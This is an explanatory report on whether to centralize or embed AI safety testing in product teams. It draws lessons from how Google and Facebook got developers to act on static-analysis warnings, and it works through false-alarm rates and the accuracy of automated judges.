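# Centralized and embedded models for spreading AI safety testing across product teams

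## What does it mean to centralize or embed AI safety testing?

An AI safety test is any check of whether an AI system behaves harmfully, or whether someone can make it do so. Companies that build AI products run these tests, usually before release and sometimes afterwards. Some tests consist of thousands of prompts and a program that grades the answers. In others, an expert spends days trying to provoke a failure, a practice known as red teaming.

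A company with dozens of products has to either centralize its AI safety testers in one team that serves every product, embed them in the product teams (the groups that each build and ship one product or feature), or divide the work between the two. A company with only one product can avoid this choice by leaving the testing to whoever built it.

For a long time, many companies chose neither model. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019, about their work on fairness and other harms of AI. Eleven of the 26 volunteered to do this work outside their official jobs. One of them described the reaction to a newly raised concern as "Whose job is this?"

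### Model tests and product tests

What a product team tests for depends on what its product can access. For example, an assistant that handles customer complaints might insult a customer or explain how to build a weapon, and a general test of the underlying language model could catch either failure. The assistant might also refund the wrong account, which a test of the model alone will miss because the model can't issue refunds until someone connects it to customer accounts.

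The model is the trained system that produces text or images. The product adds instructions, company data, tools, permissions, filters and a particular set of users. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model-level evaluation, which measures a language model's capabilities mainly through standard benchmarks, from product-level evaluation, which covers the complete system in the setting where people use it.

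Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a product can inherit a model's risks, but that good safety results from testing the model may not hold for the product. Access controls in the product may make a model's failure harmless, while a link to company email may turn a minor weakness into a leak. Their examples include a security assistant that accurately summarizes the scans it ran but never scanned the critical machines, and a medical note-taker that writes fluently but drops a "not". Palia, Gully and Brooks work at Microsoft and reason from experience and illustrative cases, so their paper shows how such failures can arise but does not measure how often they do.

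Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company tested some of its own products. Testers first tried the image generator MAI-Image-1 without safety filters and found that hostile prompts could make it produce some harmful images. They then tested it again with filters on prompts and images. Teams that later put the company's image models into consumer applications added further safeguards suited to those settings. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the concern was that a factually correct reply can still be unsafe. For example, a user might mention calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight, which a doctor would want to know about. The team brought in more than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, to judge the answers.

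This difference affects who should test. Specialists can write a model test once and reuse it for every product built on that model, but a product test requires knowledge of that product. Palia and colleagues point out that to confirm a refund went through properly, a tester has to check the resulting ledger entry and whether the customer controls the account, because the assistant's statement that it issued a refund isn't proof. The people who know the ledger work in the product team, but those who know how attackers manipulate language models often work elsewhere.

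In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the systems around them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) seem to agree that testing should start with the wider system, since the first of their eight lessons from red teaming more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft is to understand what a system can do and where people apply it.

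### Five jobs

AI safety testing involves at least five jobs: writing the tests, running them, interpreting the results, fixing the failures and deciding whether to release. A company can give each job to different people.

Writing a test means choosing a harm to look for, then turning it into prompts or scenarios and a rule for grading the model's responses. Product knowledge helps with this, but a team that knows the questions in advance can end up tuning its model to those questions and little else. That is a reason to have people outside the product team write some of the tests. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, describe two sets of tests at Google DeepMind. Developers run one set regularly to guide their improvements. The other set informs the decision on public release and uses prompts that the developers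 have not seen.

Running a test is the easiest job to hand over once the test exists and software can grade the answers. Timing matters more than who runs the test. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work, and found that red teaming often happens after a product is finished and just before launch, when the design is hard to change.

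Interpreting test results takes more judgment than comparing them with a pass mark. Red teamers look for failures on purpose, so if five of their hundred attempts to cause one succeed, it does not follow that 5% of customers will encounter the problem. Palia and colleagues add that the evidence needed depends on the decision. One confirmed serious failure is enough to justify a repair, but choosing between two versions of a product requires running the same test on both under matched conditions.

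Testing often doesn't lead to fixes. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, and found teams that had collected results but couldn't turn them into improvements. These teams couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the system that fetches documents or the model itself. This is a reason to keep interpretation close to the people who know how the parts fit together. The study covers general quality as well as safety, and most of the teams had no dedicated testing operation, so a large company with good tools may have less trouble with this.

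The last job is the launch review, where someone can approve, delay or refuse a release. Whoever does the review also accepts any risk the tests left unresolved.

Organizations divide the work in different ways. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes interviews with four practitioners connected to one e-commerce platform. One is responsible for the red-teaming protocols and reports on them to leadership, another handles safety tests before release and tracks the findings, and a research scientist picks the areas of concern for a red team that writes the prompts. By contrast, at several of the organizations that Ren and colleagues studied, the same people attacked the system and worked out the fixes.

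### Central, embedded and mixed designs

In a central design, specialists outside the product teams do the testing for the whole company. In an embedded design, each product team has its own trained safety tester who works there full time. In a mixed design, a central team supplies tools, standards and expert help while product teams run the routine tests. Mixed designs often rely on champions, who are ordinary members of a product team. The main difference between a champion and an embedded tester is that a champion promotes testing part time, alongside another job.

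The table gives the typical division of labour. Actual companies depart from it in one cell or another.

| Job | Central design | Embedded design | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Central team | Embedded specialist | Central team writes shared tests; product team adds its own |
| Running tests | Central team | Embedded specialist | Product team for routine tests; central team for high-risk products |
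| Interpreting results | Central team | Embedded specialist with teammates | Product team, with central help on hard cases |
| Fixing failures | Product team | Product team | Product team |
| Deciding on release | Central team or company-wide review | Product team's managers | Product managers for routine changes; company-wide review for high-risk ones |

Who fixes problems hardly varies between centralized and embedded testing. Only the product team can readily change its product's instructions, tools and permissions, although a fault in the model itself may have to go back to the model's developer, sometimes at another company. A central team therefore always has to persuade someone else to act on what it finds.

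The terms come partly from an older debate about where to put the people who build AI. In *aiSTROM*, a guide to AI strategy for managers, Herremans (2021) describes centralized AI teams, decentralized AI teams, and a "hub-and-spoke" hybrid that spreads AI skills across both. She says the best choice depends on the organization. The guide is about developing AI, so it provides names for these designs but no evidence about testing.

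Microsoft combines centralized and embedded testing at large scale. Its transparency report describes responsible AI champions across the product groups, assessments by product teams against a company standard, and central teams that test the more consequential systems. For the release of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and manage calendars for office workers, central staff, including the company's AI Red Team, identified the main risks. The product team then ran its own custom tests and added safeguards. One safeguard requires the agent to get the user's approval before it sends or alters anything, unless the user has already given permission. Because the agent can act for its user, it also had to pass a special review for sensitive uses.

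The same report lists more than 100 operations by the AI Red Team in 2025, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The gap suggests that most releases there go out without a dedicated operation by the central red team, though the figures can't be used to calculate a ratio because they cover different periods and a red-team operation is different from a review.

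Where testers sit is separate from whom they report to. A specialist can work with a product team every day while a manager in the central team sets her goals and pay. A central testing group can also belong to the product organization, under the executive whose launches it examines. Seating mostly affects what testers know about the product, while reporting lines affect how freely they can deliver bad news or hold up a launch. This distinction makes the word "embedded" ambiguous. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses it for outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with employee-like access but answer to someone else.

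### An invented company

A hypothetical company has 40 product teams, and each makes 2 significant changes a month to its AI product, such as adding a tool or switching to another model, for a total of 80 changes. The company's 6 central specialists can each examine 4 changes a month, so they cover 24 of the 80, or 30%. The other 56 are released without a specialist's examination.

To cover every change at that pace, the central team would need 20 specialists, 14 more than it has. Moving the existing 6 into product teams, one per team, would reduce coverage to 12 changes a month, or 15% of the total, but they would have twice as long for each change and would know the products far better. Putting a specialist in every team would take 40 specialists.

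Champions seem to require much less staff time. One champion in each team, spending a tenth of their working time on testing, equals 4 full-time people. If they worked as fast and as well as the specialists, they would examine another 16 changes, bringing the total to 40 of the 80. However, they have less training, and their time for testing comes in small pieces. In a month of 20 working days, a champion has 2 days for the team's 2 changes, or one day per change, while a specialist takes five. A champion can run a test that somebody else has prepared and recognize a result that needs an expert, but probably couldn't do the specialist's whole job in a day.

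The central team also has to decide which 24 changes to review. Microsoft handles a similar problem by asking a short set of factual questions about each planned release, and the answers automatically determine which requirements apply. This sorting makes good use of scarce experts, provided the answers are accurate and the questions identify the dangerous changes.

### Why the history of static analysis is useful

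These calculations don't show whether the hypothetical company's teams would act on the results. There is little direct evidence on this for AI, and much of it comes from sets of interviews with a couple of dozen people each. Software companies have a longer record with another kind of check.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes static analysis tools as programs that examine the source code of other programs without running them. Such a tool works out what could happen when the code runs and warns the developer about problems, such as a line that will crash if a value is missing. Even small mistakes can have serious consequences. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) opens with a 2014 bug that caused widely used software for secure internet connections to accept invalid security certificates. The article reports that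 Google's tools detect thousands of problems a day that engineers fix "by their own choice" before the code enters the company's main codebase.

Static analysis is a useful comparison for AI safety testing because specialists build the checks, but a much larger group of product developers, busy with their own deadlines, chooses whether to act on the warnings. Both kinds of test are preventive, so nobody sees the failures they prevent. Companies have deployed static analysis many times and have often measured how developers responded. In some early deployments, developers ignored tools that found real bugs. However, static analysis examines fixed text, while an AI product can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each lesson needs its own justification before anyone applies it to AI.

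A company choosing among the designs faces two questions. The first is which arrangements lead people to run tests, read the results and change the product. The second is what happens when adoption is shallow, so that a team installs a test, or a policy requires one, but the results seldom change anything. The invented company could appoint 40 champions and record a test for all 80 changes, but its products would be no safer unless somebody acted on the results.

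## Why did developers ignore bug-finding tools that worked, and what changed that?

Developers can think a bug-finding tool is useful and still not use it. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had used such tools, 16 of them professionals at a large company and four of them graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought static analysis was beneficial, but nearly all of them also described what put them off using it.

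The most common complaint, from 19 people, was that the warnings were hard to understand. A developer would learn that a line was suspect but not why, or what to write instead. Seventeen found the tools hard to adjust to their needs. Fifteen disliked how the tools fitted into their workflow, and 14 had trouble with the output, which could run to thousands of warnings, many of them false alarms. Nine complained of weak support for teamwork, including one who had no easy way to share his settings with colleagues.

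The researchers also watched participants use FindBugs, a free tool that checks Java programs. To see the full list of warnings, a developer had to leave the code and open a separate view. Four participants described this as painful, and one said it guaranteed that unmotivated people wouldn't bother. Another said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." Friction is the time, effort and interruption that a check imposes on its users. A late warning adds friction because the developer has to remember what the code was supposed to do before judging whether the warning is right.

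Twenty interviews can't establish how common each complaint is. Everyone in the study had already tried the tools, and the researchers explained their goals beforehand, which may have influenced some answers. The interviews also don't show whether removing a barrier would have led anyone to fix more bugs. Google's experience is more useful on that question, because the company tried several ways of delivering similar warnings to its engineers.

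### Google's failures with FindBugs

Starting in 2006, a small Google team called BugBot worked with William Pugh, the creator of FindBugs, to get the company's engineers to use the tool. Sadowski and colleagues describe three attempts, all of which failed.

BugBot began with a central dashboard that showed results from FindBugs, which ran every night over Google's code. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers checked the dashboard. It was outside the software they used for their daily work, and it mixed new problems with old ones, so engineers who did check it still had to work out which warnings concerned recent changes.

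The BugBot team then started reading the nightly results itself and filing bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers joined a company-wide week for addressing FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, and 1,746 of those led to bug reports. Engineers fixed 640, or 16% of the warnings they reviewed and about 7% of all the warnings.

Lack of attention can't fully explain that result, because the engineers had set time aside, looked at thousands of warnings and confirmed that many described actual bugs. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that a significant share of the bugs weren't important enough to fix. Developers also have a good reason to leave old code alone, since a repair can introduce a new bug into a program that was running well, according to Google's book chapter on static analysis. For BugBot, sorting the warnings by hand and filing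 the reports was too much work to keep up across the whole company.

BugBot's last attempt put the warnings into code review. At Google, another engineer has to read and approve every change before it enters the main codebase. FindBugs now ran automatically when someone sent a change for review, and its warnings appeared as comments beside the code. This attempt failed, although Google later succeeded with warnings in code review.

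Developers ignored the tools partly because they lost trust in them after seeing too many effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as an effective false positive if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, whether or not the fault was real. Developers could also filter warnings individually, so two people working on the same code might see different ones. The software was meant to show only new warnings but sometimes got this wrong. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) add in *Tricorder* that some results arrived late or were out of date.

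Google dropped the FindBugs integration when it replaced its code-review software in 2011. Engineers could still run the tool by typing a command, but only 35 did so in 2014, and 20 of them used it just once.

### Compiler errors

While BugBot was struggling, Google's C++ compiler team had more success. Developers can't easily avoid a compiler, because it turns their source code into a program that can run. It can report a problem as a warning, which lets the work continue, or as an error, which stops the program from being built. The team found that engineers ignored warnings, so it made its new checks errors.

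Turning on a new compiler error immediately would have broken every project that already contained the fault. The compiler team therefore first ran each new check over the entire codebase and used software to repair the existing cases. It then turned on the error, which kept the fault from coming back.

Google copied this approach for Java with a tool called Error Prone. Software drafted the repairs, divided them into small changes that each affected one project, tested them and sent them to the teams that owned the code. Those teams only had to review the changes. When Google surveyed developers who had received one, 57% were happy to have it and 41% were neutral. The other 2% were negative, and one complained that "It just created busywork for me."

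During the company-wide week, product engineers were asked to investigate old warnings and repair the code themselves. With Error Prone, specialists did nearly all of that work, and the code's owners eventually approved all the changes. The specialists were also choosier about what they reported. A check could become a compiler error only if it was easy to understand, concerned correctness rather than style, and never stopped the build for correct code. The problem it flagged also had to be easy to fix, preferably automatically. Many of the FindBugs warnings from 2009 would presumably have failed to meet these criteria.

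Google also asked developers how serious the problems were. They considered 74% of the issues that the compiler caught to be "real problems", compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. They rated 6% of the compiler's catches as critical and none of the others. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the difference to a survivor effect, in which testing and code review usually remove serious errors before code enters the codebase, so the remaining ones tend to matter less. Early warnings are therefore more likely to concern bugs worth fixing, as well as being more convenient.

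### Comments during code review

Most checks can't meet the standard for a compiler error. For these, Google built Tricorder, a platform that runs many checking programs, called analyzers, on each proposed change and posts their findings in code review. The standard there is lower, and up to 10% of an analyzer's findings may be effective false positives.

Warnings can also arrive too early. Google had tried tools that showed problems in the editor while developers were still experimenting with their code, and those fell out of use too. Developers who send a change for review expect criticism and have some time to wait. In 2015, a review of anything longer than one line took more than an hour on average, while the Tricorder team expected most analyses to finish within 5 to 10 minutes.

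Tricorder also addressed several complaints from Johnson and colleagues' interviews. By default, most analyzers comment only on lines the author has just changed. Many comments include a repair the author can apply with a click, and the reviewer can press a "Please fix" button, which adds some peer pressure. By January 2018, Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers pressed "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and authors applied about 3,000 automatic repairs.

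Better wording solved some problems without any change to the analysis. For one analyzer, 75% of the bug reports that developers filed through Tricorder came from people misreading its message. The analyzer's owners rewrote the text or linked to a fuller explanation.

Most of the developers in the 2013 interviews wanted personal settings, but Google removed the options that let individuals hide warnings in code review. Developers complained immediately. According to Google's chapter, the complaints exposed faults that people had been hiding, such as a C++ style checker that was also running on Objective-C files. Google fixed the faults and didn't bring the settings back. It does let whole projects turn on optional analyses, so that everyone working on the same code sees the same results. By January 2018, about 2,500 projects had turned on at least one of the roughly 70 available.

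Some evidence suggests that the comments changed how people wrote code. After Tricorder started showing results from a check for a redundant piece of C++, the number of cases in the whole codebase fell sharply as developers stopped adding new ones and cleaned up old ones elsewhere. For checks with more complicated fixes, the number of cases often just stopped growing.

Only two or three people maintained Tricorder in 2015, which was possible because they didn't have to write all the checks. By January 2018, people outside the team had contributed 125 of Tricorder's 146 analyzers. For example, engineers who maintain a shared software library can write a check for mistakes in using that library, and Tricorder will run it for everyone else. By contrast, few people at Google knew how to write a FindBugs check, so the BugBot team had to do all that work itself.

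### The same tool, delivered differently

Facebook came closer to an experiment with its static analysis tool, Infer, because it changed how it delivered the results to developers and kept the analysis the same. Infer can follow a fault through several files, for instance when one part of a program returns an empty value and a distant part crashes on it. At first, Infer ran nightly on all the code for Facebook's Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them.

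The fix rate, the share of reported problems that developers resolve, was near zero, even though the team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

The team then set Infer to run on each proposed change and to comment on it during code review. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false positive rate were unchanged.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations, the effort of switching context and the relevance of the reports. A developer who receives a report about an unrelated problem has to put aside the current task and figure out how other code works. During code review, the developer already has the relevant code in mind. Relevance was a problem because it is often hard to tell who should fix an old bug, and the person who caused it may have left the company. A comment on a new change usually reaches someone who knows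 the code and has a reason to care about it.

This required fast analysis. The Infer team aimed for an average of 15 to 20 minutes per change. Analyzing a whole app could take more than an hour, and the review might be over by then.

This is strong evidence that delivery matters, but it comes from one company, and the people who reported it had built the tool. They compared results before and after the switch rather than assigning developers to the two versions at random, and the nightly trial was small. The switch also changed which bugs people saw. The nightly list covered existing code, where bugs would be less important if Google's survivor effect applied, while the review comments covered new code. The switch also let a human reviewer see the warnings. These differences probably don't account for the whole jump from near zero to 70%, but they make it impossible to say how much of it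 came from timing alone.

The fix rate also depended on the kind of bug. Infer later gained a check for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and interfere with each other. Developers fixed about half of the races it reported, but they said they appreciated the reports because such errors are hard to track down.

### Who did which job

At both companies, specialists owned the checking system and product developers handled most of the results. The table shows who did what in the three successful arrangements.

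| Job | Compiler errors at Google | Tricorder comments at Google | Infer comments at Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing checks | Compiler specialists and outside contributors | Mostly engineers outside the Tricorder team | Infer team, with suggestions from product engineers |
| Running checks | Shared build system, automatically | Shared platform, automatically | Shared system, automatically |
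| Interpreting results | Developer who wrote the code | Author and reviewer of the change | Author and reviewer of the change |
| Fixing problems | Specialists draft repairs to old code; developers fix new code | Author of the change | Author of the change |
| Deciding whether code goes in | Automatic block | Reviewers and code owners | Reviewers |

The choice between central and embedded work therefore varied by job. Checks were run centrally everywhere, their results were interpreted locally, and writing them was done both centrally and locally. The data-race check shows how a product team could influence even the specialists' work. Engineers on Facebook's News Feed were about to convert part of the Android app to do several things at once, which risked introducing races. They heard about the Infer team's research and asked for help. The Infer team had planned to launch a more ambitious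 tool a year later, but instead built a simpler one that met the engineers' needs. Developers made more than 2,500 fixes in response to its reports in the year to March 2018.

Dividing the work between specialists and product teams isn't enough, though, because the failed deployments did that too. BugBot owned FindBugs and asked product engineers to make the repairs, and the Infer team did the same with its nightly list. In both cases, specialists decided which warnings mattered and handed them to people who were busy with something else. The later systems showed each warning directly to the person changing the code. The first code-review version of FindBugs also did this, but it failed because people didn't trust its results.

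Google's management didn't usually order engineers to use static analysis, so the tool builders had to persuade them with evidence that it helped. Compiler errors are an exception because engineers can't ignore them, and the specialists were able to impose them partly because they had cleaned up the old code first. At Facebook, specialists played a larger part in interpreting the results of the company's security tool, Zoncolan.

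Google also had advantages that many companies lack. Nearly all its developers share one codebase, one build system and one code-review tool, so a small team can add a check in one place and reach almost everyone. If each product team has its own tools, a central team might have to add the same check dozens of times, or rely on someone in each team to do it.

### AI reviewers and automatic repairs

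Developers still have many of the old complaints. *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) reviewed six studies of developers published between 2013 and 2024 and found that false alarms and poor messages were still leading causes of dissatisfaction. It also describes a 2022 evaluation that found inadequate warning messages in 30 of 46 tools. In a 2024 survey, only 204 of the 1,003 developers who passed a screening test had used the security versions of these tools.

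Language models can explain a problem in ordinary English and propose a repair, which might make it easier for developers to understand and fix. They can also check things that are hard to capture in a fixed rule, such as whether a code comment is clear.

Google followed its earlier pattern when it introduced an AI reviewer called AutoCommenter. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model was trained on human reviewers' comments that linked to the company's written coding advice. The model flags code that departs from the advice and adds a short explanation with a link. Its comments appear in the editor and in code review, with the same feedback buttons as other automated comments. Google released it slowly, to about 3,000 volunteers in July 2022, half of all developers a year later and the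 rest in October 2023. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that developers resolved roughly 40% of its comments.

Results on the public code-sharing site GitHub were much worse. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI review tools in 178 established projects. In 37.1% of the projects, someone had configured a tool but the researchers found no comments from it. For the four tools that had produced enough comments to analyze, between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments led to a code change, compared with 60% of comments from human reviewers in the same projects.

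Developers ignored most of these AI comments, even though they arrived during code review, the timing that had worked so well for Infer. Imprecise comments seem to be part of the reason. The two tools that commented on specific lines had rates of 6.5% and 19.2%, while the two that commented on a whole file had rates of 0.9% and 4.2%. Short comments that included code also did better, as did reviews that a developer had requested. Most of the tools relied on OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the rates may well be higher now. Including code can't be a complete remedy, because AI reviewers already do it often. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI agents made about 57 code suggestions per 100 review conversations, compared with about 21 for human reviewers.

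Comparing success rates across these studies is risky. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. It cites a deployment at Beko in which 73.8% of automated comments were resolved, and a Google system whose suggested edits addressed 7.5% of all reviewer comments. The Google figure counts human reviewers' comments that developers addressed by accepting a machine's edit, so it isn't a fix rate for an AI reviewer.

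Asada and colleagues followed results through more of the process at GA technologies, a Japanese company. Their system, Kleene, turns past comments from human reviewers into rules, and an AI reviewer applies the rules to later changes. Developers run it on their own code before a colleague sees it. Over 65 days, 464 rules had a chance to be useful:

- 259 prompted at least one draft comment.
- 195 led to a comment that the AI reviewer didn't withhold.
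- 94 led to a comment with a recorded change to the code.

The largest loss came at the start, where 205 rules never prompted a draft comment. The situations they covered may never have come up, or the AI reviewer may have failed to consult them; the company's records don't show which. A team that counted only the 94 might blame developers for ignoring good advice when much of it had never reached them. Even a draft comment doesn't always include a request for a change. When the researchers read 79 further comments that cited a sample of the rules, 45 contained no such request.

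AI can also do the repairs. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents an agent that decides whether a static analysis warning is real, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. It handled 86.3% of 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects correctly, and each warning took a couple of minutes and cost a few cents. At two minutes each, the 9,473 warnings from Google's 2009 week would take a little over 300 hours of machine time, which could be split among many copies of the agent. At the same success rate, the agent would get about 1,300 of them wrong, and somebody would have to find those errors. This is only a rough estimate, because the test used different projects and warnings from Google's, but it suggests that much of the remaining human work would be review.

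Reviewers may not have time for these warnings. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 proposed changes on GitHub within two months of its release, and that researchers worry about whether review can keep up. Some of the work it cites describes reviewers becoming less vigilant or approving changes with little scrutiny, although studies disagree about how AI affects review effort. Infer's comments worked at Facebook because the author of a change had the code in mind and was waiting to discuss it. If an agent writes the code and a hurried person approves it, there may be nobody in that position. The agent could respond to the warnings instead, as already happens on a small scale. In 273 of Kleene's 942 sessions, developers used a mode in which the system applies its own repairs without asking them.

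## How many false alarms will a product team tolerate, and who should receive them?

A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, such as a safety test flagging a polite refusal. A false negative is a real failure that the test misses. Google uses a measure called the effective false positive, which depends instead on what the developer does about the alarm.

Sadowski and colleagues describe two cases where the measures differ. A mistaken warning isn't an effective false positive if the developer rewrites the code anyway to make it easier to read, but a correct warning is one if the developer misunderstands it and does nothing. For example, a Google check correctly warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a function that builds text, but about once a week someone complained that the warning was wrong, until the team reworded it.

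A correct warning that a developer believes is wrong should count against the tool, even if that may seem unfair, because the fault stays in the code and the developer will trust the tool less next time. Counting these warnings also gives the tool's makers a reason to fix confusing messages.

### Google's 10% limit

Google allows no effective false positives among compiler errors and up to 10% among comments in code review. Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author initially chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to keep developers satisfied and matches the cutoff at other companies. The figure is therefore a rule of thumb, and the rate developers will tolerate may well be higher or lower.

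Each comment also has a "Not useful" button, and Google enforces the limit by counting clicks on it. Developers pressed it about 250 times a day in January 2018, far less often than "Please fix". If an analyzer's "Not useful" rate goes above 10%, the platform team switches it off until its authors improve it. This gives authors a reason to avoid false alarms, whereas otherwise they could send out more warnings and leave other people to deal with the false ones.

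However, clicks capture only a small share of effective false positives. Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis*, estimate that Google's developers clicked on about 0.8% of comments in 2014. A comment that a developer reads and ignores is an effective false positive, but it produces no click. Developers can also fix a problem without clicking, so the click rate doesn't show how many comments they ignore. That share could be far above 10%.

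Ljungberg and colleagues built a similar system at a company with more than 3,000 employees and tracked both what people clicked and whether the code changed. Over eight weeks the system posted 20,834 comments. The researchers estimate that developers resolved 29% of the distinct comments on lines they had changed and 5% of those on other lines. Two people made about half of all the "Not useful" clicks. One developer agreed with every comment on a change but ignored them all because they concerned lines the change hadn't touched. Many of the comments were about coding style, so developers might take safety failures more seriously. Still, a company that adopts the 10% limit for AI safety tests would do better to track whether teams fix the reported problems than to rely on clicks.

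### Why an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms

The share of alarms that are real depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of outputs that are failures, s the share of failures that the test catches, and f the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Real alarms then make up s × p of all outputs, and false alarms make up f × (1 − p). The share of alarms that are real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

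Suppose a test examines 10,000 answers from a product, and 2% of them are harmful. The test catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore catches 180 of the 200 harmful answers and flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only 180 of its 670 alarms, or 27%, are real, even though it classifies about 95% of the answers correctly.

Catching more failures would hardly help. If the test caught all 200 failures, the share of real alarms would rise only to 29%. For 90% of the alarms to be real, the test could raise no more than 20 false alarms alongside its 180 correct ones, so f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

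The next table keeps s at 90% and varies how common failures are.

| Outputs that are failures (p) | Alarms that are real if f is 5% | Value of f needed for 90% of alarms to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |

The first row might describe a red-team exercise with hostile prompts, and the last row might describe ordinary use of a fairly safe product. A test that works well in the exercise can be nearly useless as a routine check. The share of alarms that are real also falls as a team repairs its product, even if the test stays the same.

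Even 90% real alarms might not satisfy Google's limit, because developers will misunderstand or ignore some of the real ones.

### Sending alarms to specialists

Reducing f from 5% to 0.2% may be impossible. A company can instead send the alarms to people willing to sort through them, as Facebook did with its security tool, Zoncolan.

Zoncolan is a static analysis tool that looks for ways in which untrusted input could reach sensitive parts of the code behind Facebook's website. In one example, an attacker could slip a value into a web form so that submitting the form deleted the user's account. Facebook accepted more false alarms for problems like this than for ordinary crashes, because a missed one could do so much damage. It delivered the warnings in three ways:

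- Security engineers saw every alarm from regular scans of the whole codebase. They filed tasks for product teams about the real ones and told Zoncolan's developers why the others were wrong.
- When a developer proposed a change, the security engineer on call checked the alarms it raised. The engineer could block the change and help rewrite it.
- For the most reliable kinds of warning, Zoncolan commented directly on the developer's change.

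Facebook's security engineers read the alarms on a dashboard. That format had failed at Google with FindBugs, but reading alarms was part of the security engineers' job. New kinds of warning went to them first, and Facebook ran a kind of warning on proposed changes only after testing it extensively. By 2019, about a third of the kinds had reached that stage.

Zoncolan detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. Facebook gave Zoncolan's action rate, the share of its reports that led somebody to act, as above 80% in one place and close to 80% in another. Facebook knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed.

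The action rate isn't comparable to the fix rate of over 70% that Infer reached in code review, because a security engineer who files a task has acted on the report even if the product team never fixes the problem. The 11 missed bugs are only those that somebody found by other means, so nobody knows the true number.

Other companies have divided the work similarly. Sadowski and colleagues report that specialist teams at Google vet the results of some security and privacy checks before deciding whether there is a problem, and that other developers don't see these results by default. At the company that Ljungberg and colleagues studied, a specialist team had run some analyzers, sorted the output and filed bugs, while the tools developers used every day included only analyzers "built for zero false positives".

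Central triage, in which specialists sort alarms before product teams see them, doesn't always work. Google's BugBot team also sorted warnings by hand and filed reports, but engineers didn't fix most of what it reported. It probably helped Facebook's security engineers that they were looking for bugs a product team would find hard to dismiss, and that the engineer on call could reach the developer while the change was still open.

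A test's error rates are one guide to who should receive its results. Alarms from a precise test can go straight to the product team. Alarms from a noisy test for a severe harm should go to central specialists first. If a test is noisy and the harm is minor, it's probably best to switch the test off until someone improves it.

Specialists who confirm a failure also have to find the right person to fix it. According to *Fix Fast*, Facebook's 2021 article on how it repairs software faults, tasks that passed through three or more owners spent close to half their time being reassigned. Facebook added a button labelled "I'm not the right owner", which prompts software to suggest someone else.

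Triage can also use up the central team's time. The invented company from earlier has 6 central specialists and makes 80 product changes a month. If it tests 1,000 outputs per change with the error rates in the worked example, the specialists will receive about 5,400 alarms a month. At 10 minutes each, reading them would take about 890 of the 960 hours that six people work in 20 eight-hour days. Lowering f to 0.2% would cut this to about 270 hours. Grouping similar alarms would also help, since many would presumably have the same cause.

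### How often automated judges are wrong

AI safety tests often produce too many outputs for people to read, so companies use automated judges. These are usually language models with grading instructions or smaller models trained to recognize harmful text.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 outputs, 48 of which one of the researchers had labelled harmful. The most precise judge was a language model with written criteria for harm, and 39 of its 47 alarms (83%) were correct. OpenAI's moderation service was the least precise, with 13 correct alarms out of 58 (22%). Many of its false alarms were for refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

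*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on improving the safety of models that process audio, includes another comparison. An AI judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe outputs but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous.

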